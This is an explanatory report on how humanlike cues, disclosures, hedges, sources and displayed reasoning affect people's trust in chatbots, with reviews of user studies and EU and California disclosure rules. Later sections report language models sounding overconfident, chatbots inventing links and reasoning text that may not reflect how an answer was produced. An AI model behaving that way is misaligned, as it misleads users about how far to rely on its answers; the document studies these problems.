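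In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, talk to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0, an older Google model. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling), although a chatbot may only imitate either one. Each person had 18 interactions with the chatbot and rated it after every two.

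The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality the chatbot showed | Change in how humanlike it seemed | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, which supports Haresamudram's conclusion. It did not make the chatbot seem significantly more humanlike, so people can trust a chatbot more without anthropomorphising it more.

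Warmth affects trust less than competence does, but its effect is more troubling for calibration. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on competence, so warmth raised trust about as much in an incompetent chatbot as in a competent one. In this experiment, incompetence lowered trust far more than warmth raised it, but the differences in competence were large enough for people to notice. Warmth could do more harm when an answer is wrong but looks competent. The experiment can't test this, because the researchers set competence by instructing the chatbot how to behave, and measured what people thought of it rather than whether they acted on its answers.

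Humanlike features may also slow the loss of trust after mistakes. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues had a computer, an avatar or a human give people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust broke down less readily when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect they call trust resilience. Haresamudram and colleagues also cite a study in which a "smiling" voice increased and sustained trust in an agent despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy.

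Resilience is useful if a generally reliable agent has made a rare mistake, because it keeps people from trusting the agent too little. But if the agent has become permanently worse, resilience keeps people relying on it for too long. The user needs to know which has happened, and a face or a voice doesn't show it.

People can see more of a mind in an agent without trusting it more. In their first study, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video raised the average rating of the models' mental capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. But people who watched it trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7). Trust in the other two groups fell in between. People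 may want different things from a companion and a source of facts, so describing a chatbot as a companion could make it seem more like a person but less suitable for looking things up.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up study, the companion video again raised people's ratings of mental capacities. But people's answers matched Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched and even if they had watched none. Beliefs about an agent's mind can evidently change without a noticeable change in reliance. However, the study measured reliance by the agreement fraction, which also counts answers that people would have chosen without Theta.

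A narrower result suggests that how people think about an agent can affect how carefully they read its answers. Participants relied less on Theta when its reply contradicted itself, and the drop was larger among those who saw the machine video. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent replies to 57% for inconsistent ones, compared with 85% to 62% across all participants. They seem to have been more vigilant, but this isn't evidence of better calibration. Consistent and inconsistent replies were equally likely to be correct in the experiment, so rejecting the inconsistent ones would not have improved anyone's score on average. Outside the experiment, though, a contradiction is usually a good reason to check an answer.

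The form of the interaction matters too. People who watch someone else book a holiday take no risk and can't be let down. Haresamudram cites a meta-analysis suggesting that physically present robots may affect both what people report and what they do, while robots on a screen may affect only what they report. But *Talking body* cites studies in which video and live experiments gave comparable results. The use of video may help explain the weak effects on trust, but it isn't enough to explain them, since people who used the travel chatbot directly didn't trust the friendlier version significantly more either.

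When an agent completes its task successfully, trust may also already be too high for humanlike features to raise it much. Otto booked everything the user wanted, and people trusted it highly however it looked or sounded. Kadambi and colleagues included chatbots that performed badly, which made trust ratings vary much more. A meta-analysis pools both kinds of experiment, so its average may not describe either kind well.

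The purpose of the conversation could also matter. Haresamudram suggests that people booking a trip care mainly about getting it done, while friendliness matters more in conversations held for their own sake. Kadambi and colleagues report that the chatbot's manner had stronger effects when the topic was healthy living or relationship advice than when it was biology or US history, especially on how humanlike and close the chatbot seemed. But topic explained little in their main analysis, so this evidence is weaker than their results for warmth and competence. In Klein's meta-analysis, effects also varied with the kind of cue, the task's features and how structured the conversation was.

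"Humanlike" covers very different features. The robot in *Talking body* had a head, eyes and a mouth, but people rated it as less humanlike than the speaker. It did not move, and Haresamudram suggests that its body may have raised expectations that the robot failed to meet. A face and emojis are both humanlike features, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on trust.

### When a humanlike cue can inform

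It doesn't follow that designers should remove every humanlike feature. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, argue that research has concentrated on the risks and given designers little guidance on when such features help. They sort the cues into four kinds:

- perceptual cues, such as a face or an avatar
- linguistic cues, such as "I" or "please"
- behavioural cues, such as gestures or adapting to the user
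- cognitive cues, such as appearing to reason or to correct oneself

Xiao and colleagues propose that designers adjust the overall strength of humanlike cues to match the system's competence. A returns chatbot that can only look up orders might use short, plain sentences and have no invented personality. An assistant that can follow a long discussion could converse more naturally, because people would be right to expect it to keep track of what they had said. They say the goal is to give people an appropriate mental model, rather than to make the agent as humanlike as possible.

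An agent's competence can vary between questions and between skills, which makes it hard to match its manner to its competence. In the example of 100 questions, a manner that suited the assistant's average accuracy would mislead people about both the routine questions and the unusual ones. Conversational skill and factual accuracy can also differ in the same agent. A natural style would then correctly suggest that the assistant can follow a discussion, but it would be poor evidence that its medical advice is right. The agent could vary its wording with the evidence for each answer, but that works only if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right.

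Xiao and colleagues warn that people can feel uncomfortable with a system, or reject it, when it looks more capable than it is. This gives designers some incentive not to exaggerate, but only where users can see the shortfall. Anyone watching Otto could see that the robot never moved, but a patient can't see that a chatbot that sounds caring has missed a drug interaction, so the mismatch may never put the patient off.

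Humanlike cues are most informative when the state they display controls them. The robot in *Talking body* had eye lights that brightened when it spoke and dimmed when it listened. The researchers staged these signals for a video, but a working robot could connect its eye lights to its microphone. People already look at a listener's eyes, so they would know when the robot could hear them. Scripted lights would look just as natural but could mislead people about whether the microphone was on.

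## Telling people what the agent is and what it lacks

Designers can keep a chatbot's name and friendly manner and still correct the expectations these create by having it say that it is a machine, explain in general how it works, or name a human capacity it lacks. Each statement corrects a different false belief, and some of those beliefs affect reliance much more than others. The table applies this to "Nurse Clara", the health chatbot with an invented hospital career.

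| What Clara could tell a patient | False belief it could remove | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI program, not a nurse." | A trained nurse is answering and is accountable for the advice | Large, if the patient trusted Clara because of a nurse's training |
| "I write answers using patterns learned from a huge amount of text." | Clara looks up every answer in a medical reference | Uncertain, because the patient has to work out what this means for accuracy |
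| "I don't feel concern for you." | Clara's kind tone comes from someone who cares | Small, unless the patient took kindness as a sign of good advice |
| "I can't see your medical records." | Clara would notice a danger that the patient hasn't mentioned | Large, because the patient now knows to mention an allergy |

Clara lacks both feelings and access to records, but patients are more likely to be wrong about its access to records. The US adults surveyed by Chen, Kim and colleagues attributed hardly any emotion to language models, so most would learn little from a chatbot that disclaimed feelings. They were more willing to attribute cognitive capacities such as remembering. A patient who assumes that Clara remembers last week's conversation may not mention an allergy again when asking a question today.

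### Learning that the other party is a machine

People can become less cooperative with a bot when they learn that it is one. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each participant played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about which it was and misled others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants remained biased against bots even as they experienced the bot's cooperative play.

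This looks like under-trust. The participants were right about what their partner was, but they gave that too much weight compared with how the partner was playing. However, people might also cooperate less because they see nothing wrong with taking points from a machine. In that case, they could have predicted the bot's moves accurately and still betrayed it, and their trust would not need correcting.

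The same knowledge can also make people judge an agent more kindly. Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023), in *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, showed 914 US adults three text conversations between a user called Casey and a character called Neo. They told 181 of them that Neo was a friend Casey had met in a chatroom, and the rest that Neo was a chatbot. About half of the people told it was a chatbot also read an explanation of how it worked. The table shows average ratings on a four-point scale and combines groups that read slightly different introductions to the chatbot.

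| Rating of Neo | Told that Neo was human | Told that Neo was a chatbot | Also told how the chatbot worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creepiness | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.51 |
| Affinity (wanting to chat with Neo) | 2.85 | 2.98 | 3.09 |
| Social intelligence | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Agency (having its own opinions and intentions) | 3.39 | 3.25 | 3.27 |

People who thought Neo was human gave it the lowest ratings for affinity and social intelligence, although every group saw the same messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a human. They cite an experiment by Grimes and colleagues in which participants talked to an agent themselves and rated it as more engaging if they had been told it was a chatbot.

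Both experiments suggest that people hold machines to a different standard than humans, but neither standard helps much in telling whether a particular answer is right. A patient who learns that Clara is software has good reason to stop assuming that Clara has a nurse's training. How much the patient then relies on Clara will depend on what they already believe about software.

### Explaining how the chatbot works

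Xu and colleagues wrote a two-part explanation for Neo. The first part described training on a huge volume of language data, from which Neo learned which words go together and how word choices and emojis signal emotions. The second part, on personal data, stated that everything Neo knew about a user came from the chat, that Neo stored hobbies and interests on "a secured virtual computer", and that it did not register sensitive information or collect the user's location.

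People who read this text found Neo less creepy, liked it more and thought it more socially intelligent. The researchers had expected the text to make Neo seem less creepy but also less intelligent. All three effects were small, and the text accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. It had no significant effect on ratings of Neo's agency.

The fall in creepiness could be a step towards calibrated trust. In one of the conversations, Neo tells Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you." A reader might suspect that the app was using the phone's camera. If a real chatbot said this but knew only what its users typed, an explanation that removed the suspicion would leave people better informed.

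The rise in perceived social intelligence looks more like persuasion. Everyone saw the same conversations, including one in which Neo tries to comfort Casey about a grandmother's death and makes Casey more upset. The explanation included a claim that Neo could understand and interpret emotions, as an advertisement might, but no example of Neo handling people well. The effect was larger among people who knew less about AI, who would also have been less able to judge the claim.

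An explanation can persuade people and still be accurate, but the experiment can't show whether their ratings moved closer to the truth, because Neo was fictional. There was no record of how well it read emotions and no actual data policy to compare with the one in the text.

The study has other limits as evidence about reliance. Participants watched someone else's conversations, so they had no relationship with Neo and no advice to accept or refuse. Xu and colleagues didn't measure trust, and they note that people might respond differently if they used the chatbot themselves. Participants who read the explanation rated their own understanding higher (about 16.7 out of 20, against 15.0), but the researchers didn't test whether participants could predict what Neo would do.

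More than half the participants also reported working in computing or AI. People who claimed more familiarity with AI terms liked Neo more (r = 0.49) and attributed more agency to it (r = 0.31), which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't prevent anthropomorphism. But they also found Neo creepier (r = 0.57), so some of them may have tended to choose high answers throughout.

An earlier pilot study did compare people's understanding with the facts. In *What Does the Robot Think?*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) showed 45 people a video of a small robot exploring a pen and meeting a researcher. The robot chose its actions from a short list of priorities, such as avoiding obstacles, looking for humans and sleeping to save its battery. For about half the viewers, the video included a live display that highlighted whichever priority was controlling the robot.

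The researchers then asked questions such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed, and scored the answers against the robot's actual program. The robot flashed its lights and moved to encourage a person to move about, so that its heat sensor could confirm that someone was there. Viewers who saw the display scored 3.39 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.86 for the others. They were also more likely to agree that the robot was thinking (65% compared with 36%), although this difference was only just significant. They did not rate it as more intelligent.

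People can therefore understand a machine better without seeing it as less like a mind. Wortham and colleagues had expected a better understanding to make the robot seem less like one, and suggest that viewers were surprised by how many different behaviours it needed just to get around. Even with the display, some viewers misunderstood the robot, including some with science or engineering degrees who thought that it was building a 3D map or aiming for a black spot in a picture.

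### Telling children what a robot lacks

Describing how a system works tends to draw attention to what it can do. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) tested a disclosure about what a robot can't do, in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. In their study, 144 children aged eight and nine each interacted with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot told some of the children that it lacked human psychological capacities, including intelligence, self-consciousness and emotions.

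The children who heard the disclosure saw the robot as less humanlike and less alive, and they trusted it less. Xu and colleagues summarise the result as lower affinity for the robot, but these children felt as close to it as the others did. This finding offers some reassurance to any company worried that honesty about a robot's nature would spoil children's enjoyment of it.

Whether the fall in trust was justified depends on what the children had trusted the robot to do. A child who expected Nao to understand a quarrel with a friend was expecting too much. The disclosure was a good reason to expect less of Nao in that case, but it would be a poor reason to doubt its answer to a sum, because arithmetic doesn't require self-consciousness. Telling a child that a robot isn't intelligent could even cause under-trust if the child then ignored correct answers. The study used questionnaires, so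 it doesn't show whether the children would have acted on the robot's advice less often.

The disclosure was also incomplete. Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as a Wizard of Oz study, meaning that a person secretly controlled the robot. The children learned that the robot lacked social understanding, but not that a human operator was supplying some of that understanding.

Xu and colleagues think the difference in content may be why their explanation raised perceived social intelligence while disclosures to children lowered it. The children heard about a robot's limitations, whereas the adults read about a chatbot's sophisticated technology. The participants' ages and the agents also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it means a company can influence what people think of its agent by choosing which true facts to disclose.

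### From a research principle to a legal duty

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, published a set of principles for robotics that included an early version of the rule that machines should not pass as something else. Wortham and colleagues quote the fourth principle, which is that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and "instead their machine nature should be transparent".

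The principle had no legal force and did not specify what transparency would involve. Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, found that transparency's effects on trust and usefulness were complex, particularly outside industry. They also argued that a robot can engage people emotionally even when its machine nature is transparent, which fits the children's continued closeness to Nao.

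The GDPR later imposed a legal duty of transparency, but only for personal data. In *Robots and Transparency*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) explain that this duty is harder to meet with robots because people relate to a robot as if it were alive, and so may not realise that it is collecting and analysing information about them. A clear privacy notice would correct that mistake, but not necessarily a care-home resident's belief that the robot is fond of them.

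Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with the agent's identity. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers who breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December, but only for the marking of AI-generated content.

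The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Providers must give this information clearly, by the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI, or to certain systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

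The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that this duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, aims familiar from trust research. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved a draft of them in July. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in the EU's other languages.

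Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but longer or riskier conversations may need reminders, for example with AI companions or when people seek health or financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs". The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. An agent that books a table or negotiates for someone should also disclose whom it is acting for.

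The European Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly, so it applies only when there is almost no doubt about what the agent is. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they meet it. Clara's photograph would make the exception harder to claim, and the refund chatbot would need a notice too.

Article 50 requires providers to tell people that the agent is artificial but not how often it is wrong, which leaves a gap between the duty's purpose and what providers must disclose. The gap is clearest in the exception for cases where it is obvious that the system is AI. The guidelines count a system that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis as one of these cases. A doctor using it knows that it is AI but can still accept a wrong diagnosis. Other parts of the Act may impose further duties on such a system if it counts as high-risk.

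California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Business and Professions Code section 22602* (Public.law) requires the operator to issue "a clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificially generated if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. The law also excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the refund chatbot.

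The original law also required that children be reminded every three hours that they were talking to an AI, as TechInformed reported. California has since decided to replace its rules for minors with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The new law keeps periodic notices for children during long conversations and adds risk assessments, parental controls and default limits on use, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that operators' duties begin on 1 July 2027, so they were not yet in force in December 2026.

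### What developers tell their models to disclose

Laws set a minimum for companies, but a model's developer also influences how the model answers a question such as "are you a person?" The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets a business give Claude a different name and personality, and lets Claude decline to confirm which model a product runs on. But Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. This rule doesn't cover role-play the user has set up, because the user already knows the character is fictional.

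The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec cover personas under a general default against misleading users, whether through false statements or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. Explicit instructions can override the default, for instance to let the model play a character. Anthropic's wording is more specific on the question that matters most here, whether the user is talking to a human. A business can rename Claude but can't have it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

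The two companies are closer on how a model should describe its inner life. Anthropic's constitution leaves open whether Claude has any kind of experience. Under the Model Spec, a model should not confidently claim or deny being conscious, and should acknowledge that the question is debated if a user presses it. A chatbot that followed either document would not make the flat denials that the children heard from Nao.

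A patient deciding whether to take a pill can calibrate their trust in Clara without knowing whether it has experiences. They do need to know whether it can see their records, and the company that runs Clara can answer that with certainty. However, both documents describe what the developers intend, and a model may not always behave as intended.

### A user who already knows

Suppose a woman uses a general-purpose chatbot to help manage her father's medicines. She has always known that it is software. It has answered dozens of routine questions correctly, so when it wrongly tells her that an unusual combination of drugs is safe, she doesn't call the pharmacist.

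Following every rule about identity could still fail to help her. The chatbot is clearly a machine, as the EPSRC principle requires, and she has seen the notice that Article 50 requires. California's notice would not apply, since nobody has misled her into thinking that the chatbot is human. If she asked whether it was an AI, it would truthfully say yes, which she already knew.

Reminding her that the chatbot is a computer could even make matters worse. If she relies on it because she thinks computers don't get tired or forget things, the reminder will strengthen her reason for trusting it. Telling her in general terms that it was trained on "a huge amount of text" might do the same, because she could take that to mean it has read every medical textbook.

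There are still reasons to keep identity rules. The European Commission's guidelines list reducing impersonation, fraud and manipulation among the rules' purposes, and people may want to know whether they are confiding in a person even if the advice would be equally good. Knowing the agent's identity also helps calibration when someone is mistaken about it, as Clara's patient is. But a regulator can't assume that a user who knows what the agent is will also know how much to rely on it.

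California's newer law for children depends less on notices. Operators that admit children must have a protocol for responding to suicide risk, and must by default limit a child to an hour of continuous use. These measures can protect a child who fully understands that the chatbot is an AI. Lawmakers named the law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave him information about methods. In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), his mother describes him as an early adopter of AI, so he would probably have learned nothing new from a reminder that ChatGPT was software.

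For the woman with the medicines, the most useful disclosure would name a specific check the chatbot had not made. "I haven't checked this combination against a drug database" would contradict an assumption she was relying on, while she could still call the pharmacist. The chatbot would have to say this only when it had not made the check. If it appeared under every answer, it would not help her tell the unusual combination from the dozens of routine questions before it.

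## Showing confidence, sources and reasoning in conversation

A notice that a chatbot is an AI applies equally to everything it writes. To decide whether to accept a particular answer, a user needs information about that answer. A reply can include four kinds: the model's confidence, an explanation of why the answer is right, links to sources, and a display of the model's reasoning. The table shows what the woman could learn from each when she asks whether two of her father's medicines are safe together.

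| Signal | Example | What it could tell her | What would make it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think they're safe together." | How likely the answer is to be wrong | Answers with this wording are wrong more often than answers without it |
| Explanation | "They're safe because the body breaks them down in different ways." | Why the answer is right | The facts are true and support the answer |
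| Source | A link to the official leaflet for one of the medicines | Where she can check | The page exists, is reliable and supports the answer |
| Visible reasoning | "I'll compare how the body breaks down each medicine." | How the model reached the answer | The text reports what actually produced the answer |

She can't tell from the reply alone whether any of these conditions holds. Even inaccurate signals can change how much she relies on the chatbot.

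### Stated uncertainty

Small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements and is only approximate.

Phrases that express confidence or doubt help users only if they match how often the model is right, and language models have tended to sound too sure. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which both people and four language models overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions and sports predictions. Training may be part of the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether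 or not they are correct. They add that readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can overstate its confidence by leaving out a phrase of doubt.

A model's confidence is also hard to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but this gives the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the claim is true. If a model is equally likely to write "they're safe together" or "there's no known interaction", each sentence gets only part of the probability, although both make much the same claim.

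Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how hedges affect people's reliance on an AI's right and wrong answers. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the experiment is now dated. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. The AI was right on half the questions. One group saw its answers without hedges, and another had no AI. The other two groups saw hedges on half the answers, with one group seeing first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

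| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to about 52% without reducing acceptance of right answers. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller overall improvement that was not statistically significant. Even with hedges, people did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

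The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges couldn't have shown people which answers were more likely to be wrong. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Random hedges help only where mistakes are common. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong, so hedging helps on average only if an answer has at least a 43% chance of being wrong. First-person hedges lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, so their threshold is roughly 30%. These thresholds are approximate because they rest on an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a chatbot that is usually right shouldn't hedge everything.

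The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges). They did not make the system seem significantly more humanlike, even though they used "I". Most people who commented on the hedges thought the system had been unable to answer properly, but a few thought the hedges were there to protect its maker from blame. Users who read a hedge that way have little reason to check the answer.

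### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Hedges that reflect the model's own confidence can do more than prompt general caution. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured the difference between the two, called the calibration gap, and the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well readers and the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

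A reader can close the calibration gap and still not know which answers to check. In the earlier example of 100 questions, this would happen if the reader gave every answer an 86% chance of being right, which matches the assistant's average accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. This wording indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment.

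In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". But the calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, which may itself be too high. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, wording that conveys its confidence perfectly will close the gap but leave readers overconfident. Developers therefore have to check a model's confidence against its accuracy before putting that confidence into words.

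### Explanations that support an answer

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how those details affect people's answers. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with a prepared reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each reply included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

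| What the reply contained | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

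Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious, which can discourage questions that might expose a mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it included an explanation.

Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But whether adding an explanation helps depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was right half the time, and people scored slightly better with sources alone (52.6%) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. The higher score with both would come from accepting more answers, not from getting better at spotting wrong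 ones.

An explanation can also contain evidence against its own answer. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly said yes. But its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

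The researchers did not control which questions had contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. That seems worth trying, since more than two-thirds of people accepted the self-contradictory answers even though the evidence against them was in the same short paragraph.

### Sources and where to put them

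A link lets users check an answer against something the chatbot didn't write, but only if they open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly only 37.0% of the time even if they had opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they hadn't. People who open links may also answer more carefully in other ways, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

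Links can also influence people who don't open them. Several participants said that just seeing sources made Theta seem more credible. This did little harm in the experiment because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A chatbot that attached irrelevant or invented links could seem just as credible without giving users a way to check its answers.

The way an interface displays its sources affects how people use them. In He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, 372 people wrote a short essay on a policy question with the help of a conversational assistant, and had to cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four layouts:

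- a list that stayed hidden until the user opened it
- a card that popped up when the user pointed at a citation
- a list at the end of each reply
- a sidebar that lined up each source with the passage citing it

The layout had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent people thought the assistant was, but it changed how they used sources. People with the hidden list opened sources to read them 4.5 times on average, compared with 1.2 times for people with pop-up cards. After citing a source, people with pop-up cards often went straight back to writing, while people with the sidebar were more likely to go on to another source.

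The sidebar was most useful when there were many citations. He and Liu used a language model to score the essays for critical thinking, including how well people had combined several sources. With few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than people with the hidden list, perhaps because the sidebar divided their attention. This gap narrowed as citations increased, and the estimates imply that the two groups would have scored equally at about 22 citations. The average conversation contained about 26, so the sidebar's advantage in a typical conversation would have been small.

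These results don't show that any layout helped people reject false claims, because He and Liu didn't compare how people responded to right and wrong answers. They also required people to cite sources, whereas someone asking a quick question about a medicine doesn't have to, and may not look at a source no matter how prominently the interface displays it.

Sources might also help people understand how a chatbot works, by showing that it searches the web. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) asked 16 regular users of conversational search to try four versions of an interface while thinking aloud. The first showed only answers, the second added sources, and the third added the search query the system wrote from the user's question. The fourth added a line reading "Is the response in source documents?", followed by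 yes or no.

People liked the sources and often opened them, but most didn't conclude that the system had searched the web. Three who made the connection already knew more about what such systems can do. Some of the others had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they weren't sure how the sources had contributed to the answer. Degachi and colleagues conclude that revealing how the system works made the system easier to interpret only for people who already had a fairly complete mental model of it.

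The study had 16 participants, mostly well educated and used to technology, so this finding needs further testing. But it suggests that the people who most need help to understand a chatbot may be least able to interpret what it reveals. Degachi and colleagues also found that satisfaction tended to fall as the interface showed more, although everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity could have contributed.

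The researchers included the search query to show that the system used earlier parts of the conversation. People didn't understand it that way, but some copied the query into an ordinary search engine to check the answer. Information about a system can evidently help people verify its answers even if they don't learn how it works.

### Visible "thinking"

Many chatbots now display "thinking" before they answer. Some of this text shows working steps, and some describes the chatbot's intentions. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, studied the second kind. They had 234 US adults ask a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot answered, one group saw five seconds of thinking about being empathetic and supportive. Another group saw thinking about giving expert guidance, for example from "evidence-based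 strategies and insights from psychological studies". A third group saw no thinking.

The group that saw the promise of expertise rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 in the group that saw no thinking. This score combines one statement about trust with three about whether the chatbot understood the person. Supportive thinking made the chatbot seem warmer (4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.01) and more empathetic, but did not significantly raise the score for understanding and trust.

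The researchers used the same instructions to generate advice for all three groups, so the promise of expertise did not change the advice. One participant said the thinking "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the reply cited no sources and the same text could just as easily have appeared before bad advice.

Cox and colleagues' experiment shows that a statement of intentions can raise trust without any improvement in the advice. It is unclear from the experiment how much harm this does, because they did not test whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Their participants discussed personal problems, which often had no single right answer.

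### When an account of reasoning is not faithful

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. A user who sees these steps may take them as faithful evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

People often assume that ordinary explanations are faithful too. Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its explanations. Nine thought the explanations were at least partly faithful to how it had reached its answers, some because the reply cited sources and others because it set out its working step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this view.

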